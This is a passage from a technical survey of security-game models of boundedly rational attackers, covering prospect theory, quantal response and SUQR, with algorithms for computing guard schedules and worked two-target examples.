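| BRPT, fitted parameters | 0.630 | 0.48 | −1.70 |
| BRPT, standard parameters | 0.636 | 0.46 | −1.64 |
| RPT, fitted parameters, ε = 1 | 0.714 | 0.14 | −0.86 |
| Any risk-averse attacker | 0.786 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

To compute the robust schedule, the defender must consider infinitely many functions, but only each function's values at zero and at the payoffs in the table affect the attacker's choice. Concavity requires only that the slopes between neighbouring values never increase. For a fixed schedule, a linear program can therefore check whether any allowed function makes a given target the attacker's best choice.

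When the coverage is also unknown, the program multiplies coverage by felt value. Qian and colleagues found that a general solver needed about 15 minutes for three targets and returned schedules that were only locally best. Their own algorithm, BeRRA, turns the question round and asks how many guards a given payoff would require:

1. Choose a payoff r and give every target enough coverage to make an attack there worth at least r to the defender.
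2. Find the targets that no risk-averse attacker would choose under that coverage.
3. Lower the coverage of each of these until any further cut would make it a possible choice.
4. Raise r if the total is within the number of guards available, lower it if not, and repeat.

Qian and colleagues proved that step 3 does not change the possible attack set, so the reductions are safe. In their example with r = 0, step 1 requires coverage of 0.91 on target 1 and 0.5 on target 2, which is more than one guard can supply. No attacker would choose target 1 at that coverage, so step 3 lowers that target's coverage to 0.5, and one guard is exactly enough. The algorithm solved games with 50 targets in about two minutes.

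The proofs assume only that the attacker prefers a higher payoff to a lower one, so BeRRA also handles attackers who seek risk. In zero-sum games, the robust schedule is always a MAXIMIN schedule, whatever the attacker's attitude to risk.

### One definite target

Once the parameters or the felt-value function are fixed, each of these attackers has a single best target, except at a tie. The optimal schedule tends to be close to a tie, so a small error in a parameter can change which target he is predicted to attack. In the two-target game, the fitted and standard settings lead to schedules that differ by only 0.006. But if the defender plans with the fitted setting and the attacker has the standard one, he attacks A, and she gets −1.70 instead of 0.48. Changing δ from 0.6 to 0.55, one step in the parameter search, has the same effect.

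This objection is strong against BRPT but weaker against RPT. The defender loses less than 0.03 by planning with the standard setting when the fitted one is correct, so a small margin can provide a little extra coverage as protection with little loss.

Prospect theory predicted attackers' choices poorly. In the 70 games that Yang and colleagues used to compare models, it wrongly predicted 71 per cent of choices with either parameter setting, while perfect rationality wrongly predicted 67 per cent. Random guessing among eight targets would be wrong 87.5 per cent of the time. Even in the 35 games used for fitting, the fitted setting was wrong for 74 per cent of choices and perfect rationality for 73 per cent. Perfect rationality is the special case of prospect theory in which all four parameters equal 1, so the search for the best parameters probably left out that case, since it fit slightly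 better than the setting chosen.

Thakoor, Jabbari and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in *Exploiting Bounded Rationality in Risk-based Cyber Camouflage Games*, where attackers choose among disguised computers. People facing the same defence choose differently, so there may be no value of the risk parameter that makes everyone's choice the best one. Thakoor and colleagues therefore fit the parameter by assuming that attackers are more likely to choose options with higher prospects. They use this randomness only for fitting, and their defender still plans against an attacker who always takes the highest prospect. They also propose a version that minimises regret, the gap between what the defender gets and what she could have got had she known the attacker's preferences. They consider this less conservative than Qian and colleagues' worst case.

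A risk-averse attacker may prefer to divide his effort among several targets. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies players whose payoffs also depend on outside conditions unknown in advance. Suppose one hunting ground gives a poacher a payoff of 1 in wet weather and 0 in dry weather, another does the reverse, and wet and dry weather are equally likely. Under one of Sinha's measures, an uncertain payoff X has the value −(1/r) log E[exp(−rX)], where a higher r means more risk aversion. With r = 2, either ground alone is worth 0.28 to the poacher, but dividing his effort equally is worth 0.5, because his average payoff is then 0.5 in either weather.

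Sinha proves that under two conditions the attacker has exactly one best response to each schedule, often a mixture of targets. This response changes continuously with the schedule, so a tiny change in coverage cannot cause a sudden switch from B to A. The first condition is that averaging two payoffs that vary differently with the weather always makes the attacker strictly better off. The second rules out tied targets whose payoffs in every kind of weather make them interchangeable. In simulations based on data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets.

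The model has limits as a description of a single attack. It averages over the guard's position before it applies risk aversion, so the attacker is averse to outside uncertainty, such as the weather, but not to the risk of capture. Without outside uncertainty, he chooses as a perfectly rational attacker would, and the two-target game keeps its tie at 0.6. Hedging also makes more sense for a poacher with many snares than for someone who can strike only once. Finding a schedule within a small fixed error of the optimum is also NP-hard.

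Experiments with people suggest another way to drop the assumption that the attacker is certain to choose one particular target. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (2015) found that people weigh probabilities unevenly, but not along the curve that prospect theory describes. Combining prospect theory with a model in which people choose partly at random improved the paper's predictions.

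## Attackers who choose better targets more often, but not always

Quantal response is a model in which the attacker may choose any target but chooses better ones more often. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it to game theory in 1995. An attacker who sees the schedule attacks target t with probability

```
q(t) = exp(λ Uᵃ(t)) / Σₛ exp(λ Uᵃ(s))
```

where the sum runs over all targets. The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly his choices follow his expected payoffs. At λ = 0 every exponential equals 1 and he picks at random. As λ grows towards infinity, the best target takes all the probability, and targets that tie for best share it equally. In between, each extra point of expected payoff multiplies a target's odds by exp(λ).

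An attacker behaves in exactly this way if he misjudges each target's expected payoff by a random amount and then picks the target that looks best to him, provided his errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. The standard deviation of the errors is then π/(λ√6), or about 1.7 points at λ = 0.76, a value that comes up repeatedly below.

McKelvey and Palfrey gave every player this noise, but Yang and colleagues give it only to the attacker. The defender has a computer to choose her schedule, and noise in her choice could only make her worse off. Yang and colleagues also considered level-k reasoning, a rival model in which people think a limited number of steps ahead about one another. They set it aside because an attacker who can see the schedule doesn't have to guess what the defender will do.

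The defender maximises an average over all targets, Σₜ q(t) Uᵈ(t), whereas COBRA maximised a worst case over some of them. This removes the hard cutoff. If the defender lost 80 instead of 8 from an unopposed attack on A, COBRA with ε = 2 would keep the coverage there at 0.7. Against a quantal attacker with λ = 0.76, the best coverage would rise to about 0.86, because A has some probability of being attacked under every schedule.

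### Estimating λ from choices

Yang and colleagues estimate λ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed choices most probable. If Nₜ of N people attacked target t, the quantity to maximise is

```
log L(λ) = λ Σₜ Nₜ Uᵃ(t) − N log Σₜ exp(λ Uᵃ(t))
```

summed over all the games played. The function is concave, so a simple search finds the best λ. At that λ, the average expected payoff that the model predicts for the attacker equals the average over the targets people really chose.

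Suppose 40 people play the two-target game at x = 0.7 and eight of them attack A. B is 2 points better for the attacker and was chosen four times as often, so exp(2λ) = 4 and λ is about 0.69. If one more of the 40 had attacked A, the estimate would be 0.62, so 40 choices give only a rough estimate of λ. Choices made at x = 0.6 would give no information about λ, because the model predicts an even split there for every λ.

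Yang and colleagues estimated λ = 0.76 from the COBRA experiments with students and λ = 0.55 from the Mechanical Turk games that they also used to fit prospect theory. An extra point of expected payoff roughly doubles a target's odds of being attacked when λ = 0.76 and multiplies them by 1.7 when λ = 0.55.

### The two-target game against a quantal attacker

B is better than A by 20x − 12 points, so the attacker chooses A with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ(20x − 12))). Under the SSE schedule, x = 0.6, that is one half, and the defender earns 0.5(−2) + 0.5(0.6) = −0.7. She does much better at x ≈ 0.715, where he attacks A only 15 per cent of the time and she earns about −0.01. Her best schedule depends on λ as follows:

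| λ | Best coverage on A | Chance he attacks A | Defender's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 28% | −0.14 |
| 0.76 | 0.715 | 15% | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 5% | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 2% | 0.40 |
| ∞ (SSE) | 0.60 | 0% | 0.60 |

The defender does worst against an attacker between the random and the perfect, with λ near 0.25. She can do no better against him than MAXIMIN, because he pays too much attention to the schedule for her to ignore his response, but chooses too erratically for her to steer him. A random attacker ignores the schedule, so she can guard A all the time and accept the small losses at B. A perfect attacker responds exactly to the schedule, so she can steer him to B with very little extra coverage.

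The value is a curved function of the coverage and can have several peaks in larger games, so finding the best schedule requires methods other than the MILPs above.

### Promised and realised value

The figure of −0.7 for the SSE schedule has nothing to do with λ = 0.76. The two targets tie at x = 0.6, so the attacker splits his choice evenly at every finite λ, even an enormous one. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, turn this observation into a theorem about Stackelberg games in general. Take an SSE schedule and the set of targets that tie for the attacker's best. Then

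```
promised value  =  the largest Uᵈ(t) among the tied targets
realised value  →  the average of Uᵈ(t) over the tied targets,  as λ → ∞
```

The proof is that the probability of an attack on any target outside the tie approaches zero as λ grows, and targets with equal expected payoffs for the attacker are equally likely to be attacked at any λ. In the two-target game, the promised payoff is 0.6 and the average is −0.7.

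Such ties are common in SSE schedules. At the optimum, some of the constraints that make the chosen target a best response usually hold with equality, and each equality is a tie between that target and another. Duplicates in real systems, such as backup servers and paired gateways, create more ties.

The usual remedy, a tiny adjustment that breaks the tie, works poorly against a quantal attacker. At x = 0.61 and λ = 0.76, he still attacks A 46 per cent of the time and the defender earns −0.58. To hold attacks on A to one in ten, she must make B worth 2.9 points more to him than A, which takes a coverage of 0.745. The gap she needs is proportional to 1/λ, so it shrinks only as he chooses more precisely. As λ grows, the best value she can achieve approaches the SSE value, provided that she can come arbitrarily close to that value with schedules that leave him a single best target, but the schedules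 that achieve this are not the SSE schedule.

Rahman and colleagues tested the idea on computer networks, where the defender places decoys and the attacker picks a machine to break into. Their networks have 8 or 16 machines with real, published software flaws, and the payoffs come from two versions of a standard severity score. In the 16-machine game with the newer score, five targets tie, and the defender's payoffs at them differ by only 1.3 points. The SSE schedule's predicted value is −76.92, and its actual value is about −77.45. With the older score, nine targets tie, the predicted value is −63.1 and the actual value is near −80. The attacker who is worst for the defender again has an intermediate λ. In the 8-machine game with the newer score, the defender's best value is −47.34 at λ = 0.1, −51.19 at λ = 0.5 and −48.94 in the SSE.

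They then tested what happens when the defender guesses λ wrongly. With six assumed values, six true values and four games, they made 144 comparisons, and the quantal schedule beat the SSE schedule in every one. They also tested the schedule for λ = 2 against 18 simulated attackers, some of whom did not follow quantal response. It did better than the SSE schedule against twelve, about the same against two and slightly worse against four. Those four nearly always picked the single target that the SSE assumes they will attack.

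The headline result is a gain of 46 to 175 per cent across 25 settings of the game's parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In the 16-machine game with the newer score, the gains over the 36 comparisons range from 0.03 to 0.49 points on a loss of about 77, or well under one per cent. With the older score, the gain is about 18 per cent. Rahman and colleagues explain that they rebuilt and rescaled the payoffs for each setting, so points are not comparable across settings, and they acknowledge that the absolute margins are modest. Percentages are also a poor measure here because the zero point of a payoff scale is arbitrary. In the two-target game, moving from −0.70 to −0.01 is a 99 per cent improvement. Subtracting 10 from all the defender's payoffs would change nothing about the game, but the same improvement would then be 6 per cent.

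All the attackers in this study are simulated, and both networks draw on the same eight flaws. The study therefore shows that the SSE schedule is fragile against smooth errors, which the theorem already implies, but not that hackers make such errors. Its advice to use λ = 5 when in doubt also does not carry over to every game. In the two-target game, λ = 5 leads to x = 0.64, which gives the defender −0.28 if the true λ is 0.76. This is better than the SSE schedule but worse than MAXIMIN's −0.14.

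### Extra weight on the least-guarded target

In structure one of the treasure game, the pirates averaged −2.19 against students who could read the DOBSS schedule. This is worse for the pirates than the average of about −1.4 that quantal response predicts with λ = 0.76. The prediction is close to the result of random picking because all eight doors are within 0.4 points of one another for the student.

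Yang and colleagues suggest one reason. People like a sure thing, so they are drawn to the target with the least coverage beyond what its expected payoff justifies. Their QRRU model, short for quantal response with rank-related expected utility, adds a bonus for it:

```
q(t) is proportional to exp(λᵤ Uᵃ(t) + λₛ Sₜ),   Sₜ = 1 if t has the least coverage, otherwise 0
```

Fitting the model to the Mechanical Turk choices gives λᵤ = 0.6 and λₛ = 0.77. The bonus therefore doubles the odds that the attacker picks the least-guarded target, about as much as 1.3 extra points of expected payoff would. In structure one, doors 1 and 6 are unguarded, and giving both the bonus moves the prediction to about −1.7, which closes some of the gap.

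The bonus matters most when an attack on the least-guarded target would do the defender serious harm. When Yang and colleagues chose payoffs that made this so, more than a tenth of players attacked the target left nearly unguarded by the schedule based on plain quantal response. In the two-target game, B has the least coverage under any sensible schedule, so the bonus helps the defender.

QRRU brings back the kind of sudden jump that quantal response removes. With the fitted weights, an attacker in the two-target game chooses A 88 per cent of the time when A's coverage is just below one half, and 61 per cent of the time when it is just above. It is hard to believe that anyone reacts so sharply to the difference between coverage of 0.499 and 0.501.

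### Subjective utility quantal response

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, keep the random choice but drop expected payoff. A person looking at eight doors, each with a probability, a prize and a penalty, may not multiply anything. He may just form an overall impression in which each number counts for something. Subjective utility quantal response (SUQR) writes this as a weighted sum of the coverage xₜ, the attacker's reward Rₜ and his penalty Pₜ, which is negative:

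```
q(t) = exp(w₁xₜ + w₂Rₜ + w₃Pₜ) / Σₛ exp(w₁xₛ + w₂Rₛ + w₃Pₛ)
```

The formula needs no separate λ, because multiplying all three weights by a constant has the same effect. The log-likelihood is again concave. Nguyen and colleagues fitted the first set of weights to ten games played by 33 people, and later refitted them for two other settings:

| Players | Coverage w₁ | Reward w₂ | Penalty w₃ |
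|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers, 8 targets | −9.85 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Israeli intelligence experts, 8 targets | −11.0 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Mechanical Turk workers, 24 targets | −15.29 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

With the first set, adding 10 percentage points of coverage deters people as much as removing 2.7 points of reward. A point of penalty counts less than half as much as a point of reward. The penalty counts even at a target with no guard, where it can never apply. Changing it from −1 to −10 there makes people about four times less likely to attack. This would be an odd way to reason, but it could well be how people skim a screen full of numbers.

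SUQR also fits much better. Nguyen and colleagues tested both models on 100 other sets of payoffs, and a chi-squared test accepted the predicted distribution of choices for 51 per cent of them under SUQR and 8 per cent under plain quantal response. The λ of 0.76 in plain quantal response came from the earlier student data, but refitting it to Mechanical Turk workers in other games gave 0.77, so an outdated value does not explain the gap. A version of SUQR that also included the defender's reward and penalty passed for only 44 per cent. SUQR still fails the test about half the time, so it too is a rough description. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* also found that SUQR predicts people better than plain quantal response does.

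In the two-target game, SUQR with the first set of weights describes an attacker who is wary of A at any coverage above 0.55, so the defender needs less of it:

| Model of the attacker | Best coverage on A | Defender's value | What x = 0.6 would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | 0.715 | −0.01 | −0.70 |
| QRRU | 0.685 | 0.06 | −0.22 |
| SUQR | 0.67 | 0.17 | −0.14 |

If the defender plans with SUQR and the attacker follows plain quantal response, she earns −0.10. A small error in one parameter of the prospect-theory models could cause a far larger loss.

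The linear weight on coverage worked poorly in games that people played repeatedly. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2016) surveys follow-up work in which people played poachers over several rounds. The players attacked places with moderate to very low coverage. A straight line describes that pattern badly, and the fitted weight on coverage came out positive, as if guards attracted poachers. A later model called SHARP transforms coverage with a curve before weighting it, and the fitted curve was S-shaped. People treated low and medium chances of capture as smaller than they were and high chances as larger, the reverse of what prospect theory predicts.

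### Scale, duplicates and mixed crowds

Like the margin ε, λ can be interpreted only relative to the payoff scale, because doubling all the attacker's payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ. Researchers do not always allow for this. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021) simulates attackers with λ = 0.8 in games whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Rahman and colleagues take the range from 0.5 to 2 from studies of people, but an attacker's payoff in their networks can reach about 100. At λ = 0.8, an attacker choosing between two targets that differ by a tenth of the top reward favours the better one by odds of 1.08 to 1 in Żychowski and Mańdziuk's games, which is close to random choice. The odds are 2.2 to 1 in the treasure game and about 3,000 to 1 in Rahman and colleagues' networks, where the choice is close to perfect.

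Rescaling the payoffs before fitting would make the values of λ comparable, but it would not settle whether people choose more carefully when the stakes rise. The students earned 15 cents a point and Yang and colleagues' later players earned one cent, yet the students' λ predicted the later choices about as well as the λ fitted to Mechanical Turk workers. Perhaps people respond more to the numbers on the screen than to the money. We can't infer much from either payment about how someone risking prison would choose.

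Another weakness of quantal response is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of two targets depends only on those two targets. Suppose B is a building with two identical doors that the same guard protects, and the defender lists each door as a separate target. At x = 0.715 and λ = 0.76, the predicted chance of an attack on A falls from 15 to 8 per cent and the defender's predicted payoff rises from −0.01 to 0.06, although only the list has changed. A real attacker would probably choose a building first and then a door.

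Mai and Sinha (2022) build such a model, nested quantal response, in *Choices are not independent*. It groups similar targets and allows choices within a group to be correlated. They show how to solve it approximately and report advantages over plain quantal response. The objection applies directly to the work of Rahman and colleagues, whose networks contain many copies. They accept it and name the nested model as their next step.

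The model also uses a single λ for all attackers. Nguyen and colleagues found λ = 0.77 for Mechanical Turk workers and 0.91 for intelligence experts, a difference that would change the best coverage in the two-target game by less than 0.01. Differences within a group may matter more. Suppose half the attackers choose perfectly and half choose at random. At x = 0.7, a quarter of all attacks then hit A, and a defender who fits one λ to this gets 0.55. The fitted model predicts that raising the coverage to 0.8 would cut attacks on A to 10 per cent, but they would stay at 25 per cent, because the perfect attackers already avoid A and the random ones ignore coverage. Planning with λ = 0.55, she plays x = 0.73 and earns about −0.12. Her best choice is the SSE schedule with the coverage raised just above 0.6 to break the tie, which would earn her −0.05.

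An attacker may spread his attacks over several targets on purpose rather than by mistake. Sinha's risk-averse poacher divides his effort this way, and a defender who fitted λ to his attacks would mistake his caution for noise.

### Learning the response from data

A quantal attacker is in one respect easier to learn about than a perfect one, because the frequencies of his choices show how much he prefers one target to another, while a perfect attacker's choice shows only which target he likes best. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) calls this "the blessing of bounded rationality" in its subtitle.

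Attacks on airports are rare and so yield little data, but poachers set out often, and De Nittis and Trovò point to wildlife protection as the area where learning is most practical. In real data of this kind, rewards and penalties seldom change, so nobody can estimate their weights separately. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) therefore replaces the reward and penalty terms with one constant per target, making the attack probability proportional to exp(w₁xₜ + cₜ). The paper also notes that SUQR is equivalent to conditional logistic regression, a standard statistical tool.

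De Nittis and Trovò describe a more general method that gives each target its own function of coverage and needs to observe the attacker under only three schedules. In the linear case with n targets, each function has a slope and a constant, and one constant can be set to zero, which leaves 2n − 1 unknowns. Each schedule reveals n − 1 ratios between attack frequencies, so two schedules give one ratio too few, and three are generally enough. The method needs every target to draw a reasonable share of the attacks, because the frequency of very rare attacks can't be measured reliably. It also assumes that the attacker does not change.

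Poachers change their behavior over time, and the SHARP model is meant to capture this. For each kind of target, it subtracts failures from successes, divides by the number of attempts, and averages the result over the rounds so far. A high average makes similar targets more attractive in the next round. For kinds of target that nobody has tried yet, the model uses the record of the most similar ones.

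In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) let the defender choose schedules in order to learn about the attacker, whereas in the work described so far she learned from whatever schedules she happened to use. The defender, whom they call the leader, knows λ but not some parameters of the follower's costs. In each round she takes the action with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much one observation is expected to narrow down the unknown parameters, and then updates her estimate by maximum likelihood. In a second version, she minimises her expected cost minus a multiple of this information, and the multiple shrinks towards zero so that she explores early and exploits later. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimates in both versions converge to the true values.

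In a security game, the defender may have to accept a much larger loss to learn faster. Suppose the defender in the two-target game knows everything, including λ = 0.76, except the attacker's reward at A. The most informative coverage is about 0.56. She learns as much from one attack at that coverage as from four at 0.715, but the attacker chooses A nearly two times in three, and her expected payoff is −1.29. She would lose only about 0.03 in total over four attacks at 0.715. She should therefore stay at 0.715 and wait for more attacks, unless they are too rare for that.

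The simulations by Chen and colleagues give weaker support to the same conclusion. Active learning got close to the best action sooner, but the method without exploration caught up over 100 rounds. The simulated games had continuous actions and quadratic costs rather than choices among targets, and no people took part.

Żychowski and Mańdziuk use no formula for the attacker. They train a neural network to predict the defender's payoff from her coverage, then use an evolutionary search to find the schedule with the highest predicted payoff. In 90 simulated games with up to 128 targets, the results were close to those of a search that used the attacker's true model. In the largest one-step games against a quantal attacker, for instance, the defender averaged −0.529 with the network, −0.526 with the true model and −0.578 with the exact SSE. The weak point is the training data, which for each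 game consisted of 5,000 random schedules, each with the defender's exact expected payoff. A real defender sees one attack at a time, each of which succeeds or fails, and would not want to try thousands of random schedules to learn more.

In another line of research, the defender adjusts her schedule from round to round instead of predicting the attacker. She aims to do nearly as well as the best fixed schedule in hindsight, whatever sequence of attacker types she faces. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) notes that earlier work of this kind allowed only one attacker, making one attack, per round, which does not fit poaching or a crime wave. It studies the case where the number of attacks varies.

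## Computing the best schedule against quantal response

With two targets, the defender can find her best schedule against a quantal attacker by trying many values of x and comparing the results, but with hundreds there are too many combinations of coverages to try. DOBSS does not help either, because its 0/1 variables select a single attacked target, and a quantal attacker may attack any target.

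### A ratio of sums of exponentials

Write the defender's payoff from an attack on target t as dₜ + gₜxₜ, where dₜ is her penalty there and gₜ is the amount that full coverage adds to it. For an attacker with reward Rₜ and penalty Pₜ, let aₜ = exp(λRₜ) and bₜ = λ(Rₜ − Pₜ). The weight that quantal response gives to target t, exp(λUᵃ(t)), is then aₜ exp(−bₜxₜ). With m guards, the defender solves

```
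maximise     Σₜ aₜ exp(−bₜxₜ) (dₜ + gₜxₜ)  /  Σₜ aₜ exp(−bₜxₜ)
subject to   Σₜ xₜ ≤ m,   0 ≤ xₜ ≤ 1
```

This objective is not concave. A concave function never dips below the straight line between two points on its graph, so a search that climbs until no nearby point is higher must end at the true maximum. In the two-target game with λ = 0.76, the defender expects −8 at x = 0 and −0.70 at x = 0.6. At the midpoint, x = 0.3, a concave function would give her at least −4.35, but she expects only −4.93. The curve in this game still has only one peak, but larger games can have several, and a climbing search may stop at one that is not the highest.

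BRQR (Best Response to Quantal Response) was the first method for this problem. It runs a standard nonlinear solver from many random starting schedules and keeps the best one it finds. More starts improve the odds of finding the best possible schedule, but the defender cannot tell from the output whether she has found it.

Solving from many random starts may be good enough for small games. Rahman and colleagues used 50 random starts for each of their network games, and 49 or 50 of them converged each time. The defender's best payoff differed by no more than 0.01 between repeated runs, and a full solution for 16 machines took less than a second. The researchers recommend a more principled method for larger games, or when the defender needs a guarantee.

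### Guessing the value and testing the guess

Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, supply such a method. They search for the best value first and let the schedule follow from it. Suppose the defender guesses that she can earn r. The bottom of the ratio is always positive, so she can multiply through by it. A schedule earns at least r exactly when

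```
Σₜ aₜ exp(−bₜxₜ) (dₜ + gₜxₜ − r)  ≥  0
```

To test the guess, she finds the schedule that maximizes the left side. If the maximum is zero or more, some schedule earns at least r, and r becomes the new lower bound on her best value. If the maximum is negative, no schedule earns that much, and r becomes the new upper bound. She then guesses the midpoint of the remaining interval and repeats until the interval is narrower than a tolerance η. The first lower bound can be the payoff of any schedule, such as an even spread of guards, and the first upper bound can be her largest reward for stopping an attack.

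In the two-target game with λ = 0.76, an even split earns −2.28 and the largest reward is 3, so the first guess is 0.36. The two terms of the sum are then:

| Coverage on A | Term for A | Term for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2.36 | 0.24 | −2.12 |
| 0.70 | −0.64 | −0.34 | −0.98 |
| 0.80 | −0.08 | −2.56 | −2.64 |

The sum peaks at about −0.97, near x = 0.695. Since it never reaches zero, no schedule earns as much as 0.36, and the interval shrinks to between −2.28 and 0.36. The next guess, −0.96, is achievable because even the SSE schedule earns −0.70. After ten halvings, the interval is less than 0.01 wide and contains the true value, about −0.01.

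Each test is easier than the original problem because it involves no division, and each term in the sum depends on the coverage of a single target. The targets affect one another only through the limit on guards. But the terms still curve upward in some places and downward in others as coverage changes, so a hill-climbing search could wrongly reject a reachable value. Yang and colleagues offer two ways around this problem.

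### GOSAQ: a change of variables

GOSAQ, for Global Optimal Strategy Against Quantal response, replaces each coverage with yₜ = exp(−bₜxₜ). This variable is 1 when the target has no guard and falls towards zero as coverage deters the attacker. Since xₜ = −(ln yₜ)/bₜ, the test becomes

```
minimise     Σₜ aₜ (r − dₜ) yₜ  +  Σₜ (aₜ gₜ / bₜ) yₜ ln yₜ
subject to   − Σₜ (ln yₜ) / bₜ ≤ m,   exp(−bₜ) ≤ yₜ ≤ 1
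```

The objective is the earlier sum with its sign reversed, so r is achievable if the minimum is zero or less. The first part is linear in each yₜ. The second part is convex because y ln y is convex and its coefficient is positive in every security game. Guarding a target helps the defender, which makes gₜ positive, and hurts the attacker, which makes bₜ positive. The guard limit also gives a convex region, because −ln y is convex.

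Every local minimum of a convex problem is a global minimum, so a solver can find it in polynomial time. When the search stops, the defender's best value and the payoff of her schedule both lie in the final interval, so she loses at most η. If guards can stand at any targets and there is one quantal attacker with a known λ, computing the best schedule is therefore not hard, even though the objective is not convex.

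### PASAQ: two curves made of straight segments

PASAQ, for Piecewise linear Approximation of optimal Strategy Against Quantal response, keeps the coverages as variables. Multiplying out the test leaves only two curves for each target, exp(−bₜx) and x exp(−bₜx). PASAQ replaces each with K straight segments of equal width. Let sₜₖ and uₜₖ be the slopes of the two approximations on segment k, and let xₜₖ be the part of the coverage that falls in that segment. The test is then a MILP:

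```
minimise     Σₜ aₜ (r − dₜ) (1 + Σₖ sₜₖ xₜₖ)  −  Σₜ aₜ gₜ Σₖ uₜₖ xₜₖ
subject to   Σₜ Σₖ xₜₖ ≤ m,   0 ≤ xₜₖ ≤ 1/K
             zₜₖ / K ≤ xₜₖ,   xₜ,ₖ₊₁ ≤ zₜₖ,   zₜₖ ∈ {0, 1}     for k = 1, …, K − 1
```

The last line makes the segments fill in order, as in BRPT. With ten segments, each target needs nine 0/1 variables, the same number as in BRPT, but PASAQ must solve its program once for every guess of r.

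In the two-target game, the number of segments affects how close PASAQ comes to the best schedule. Between breakpoints, the approximated payoff is a ratio of linear functions, which has no peak there, so the solution always falls on a breakpoint. With K = 5, the breakpoints nearest the true optimum of 0.715 are 0.6 and 0.8. PASAQ returns 0.8, and the defender earns −0.19. With K = 10, it returns 0.7, and she earns about −0.02, which is close to the maximum.

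Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss:

```
loss  ≤  2 C₁ / K  +  (C₂ + 1) η
C₁ = H · ((D₁ + D₂) b + g),     C₂ = 1 + H,     H = (largest aₜ / smallest aₜ) · exp(b)
```

Here b and g are the largest bₜ and gₜ, and D₁ and D₂ are the defender's largest reward and penalty in absolute value. The bound falls towards zero as K grows and η shrinks, so the defender can get as close to the optimum as she likes.

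The bound is useless for choosing K, however. In the two-target game, H is about 9,100 and C₁ is about 855,000. K would have to exceed 17 million before the first term fell below 0.1, even though the defender's payoffs span only 11 points. Most of this comes from exp(b), which reflects the assumption that the approximation is worst where the attacker's weights are smallest. Support for using ten segments comes from experiments instead.

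### When guards cannot go everywhere

Many defenders can use only certain assignments. An air marshal's flights must connect, for instance. The coverages must then come from a probability distribution over the allowed assignments. If pⱼ is the probability of assignment j, and Aₜⱼ is 1 when that assignment covers target t and 0 when it does not, then

```
xₜ = Σⱼ Aₜⱼ pⱼ     for every target t,     Σⱼ pⱼ = 1,   pⱼ ≥ 0
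```

PASAQ can include these conditions unchanged because they are linear in the coverages. The program remains a MILP with the same error bound.

In GOSAQ they become −(ln yₜ)/bₜ = Σⱼ Aₜⱼ pⱼ, which is the equation of a curve. The midpoint between two points on a curve generally lies off it, so the allowed region is no longer convex. The solver may stop at a schedule that is only locally best, and a reachable value of r can then fail the test. GOSAQ therefore loses its guarantee but still works as a heuristic.

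The difficulty comes from the equality, which is not a convex constraint. If guards may skip targets on their routes, each target's coverage need only be at most what the assignments supply, and the constraint becomes −(ln yₜ)/bₜ ≤ Σⱼ Aₜⱼ pⱼ, which is convex. Yang and colleagues keep the equality, which suits a guard who protects every target on the route whether or not the defender wants it protected.

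### How the three methods compared

Yang and colleagues tested BRQR, GOSAQ and PASAQ on 50 random games per setting, with λ = 0.76 and payoffs on the scale of the treasure game. They ran BRQR with 20 and 100 starts and PASAQ with 5, 10 and 20 segments.

In the first set of games, which had up to 1,000 targets, guards could go anywhere. GOSAQ earned the defender the most. PASAQ's schedules improved with more segments and were nearly as good as GOSAQ's with more than ten. BRQR's schedules fell behind quickly as the number of targets grew, and going from 20 starts to 100 barely helped. With 100 starts, BRQR was also the slowest. Its results here don't contradict the good results that Rahman and colleagues got from random starts, since their largest game had 16 machines. Lowering the tolerance η below 0.1 brought no substantial gain.

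The second set of experiments restricted the guards' assignments. GOSAQ still found the best schedules, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of targets. PASAQ's schedules were again nearly as good when it used more than ten segments, and it took less than 4 minutes for 200 targets and 12,000 allowed assignments. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend GOSAQ when assignments are unrestricted and PASAQ when they are restricted. The US Coast Guard's patrol system in the port of Boston uses PASAQ.

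The timings for restricted games are only a rough guide to solving times for real patrols. Yang and colleagues generated each allowed assignment by setting every target to covered or uncovered at random, so the assignments don't resemble real flight routes. The program also has to list every assignment, and realistic routes can number far more than 12,000.

A common remedy for long lists of assignments is branch-and-price, which adds an assignment to the program only when it would improve the schedule. Yang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Scaling-Up Security Games with Boundedly Rational Adversaries*, built such a method for these attacker models and found that it did not scale, because the problem is not convex. Their alternative, BLADE, is a cutting-plane method. It starts with a set of coverages that is too large and adds linear constraints to remove those that no mixture of assignments can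 produce.

### Choosing targets, and facing several attackers

Sometimes the defender also decides which targets exist. In *Safe Delivery of Critical Services in Areas with Volatile Security Situation*, Mai and Sinha (2022) study an organiser who must choose which vaccination centres to open from a list of possible sites and divide guards among the open centres. The attacker chooses among the open centres by quantal response.

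The same binary search applies, but the test now includes a yes-or-no choice for every site. A naive MILP would multiply each choice by each of the K segments of coverage, which adds K variables and 3K constraints per site. Mai and Sinha avoid these products with one extra constraint per site that allows coverage only if the site is open. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/K, as in PASAQ.

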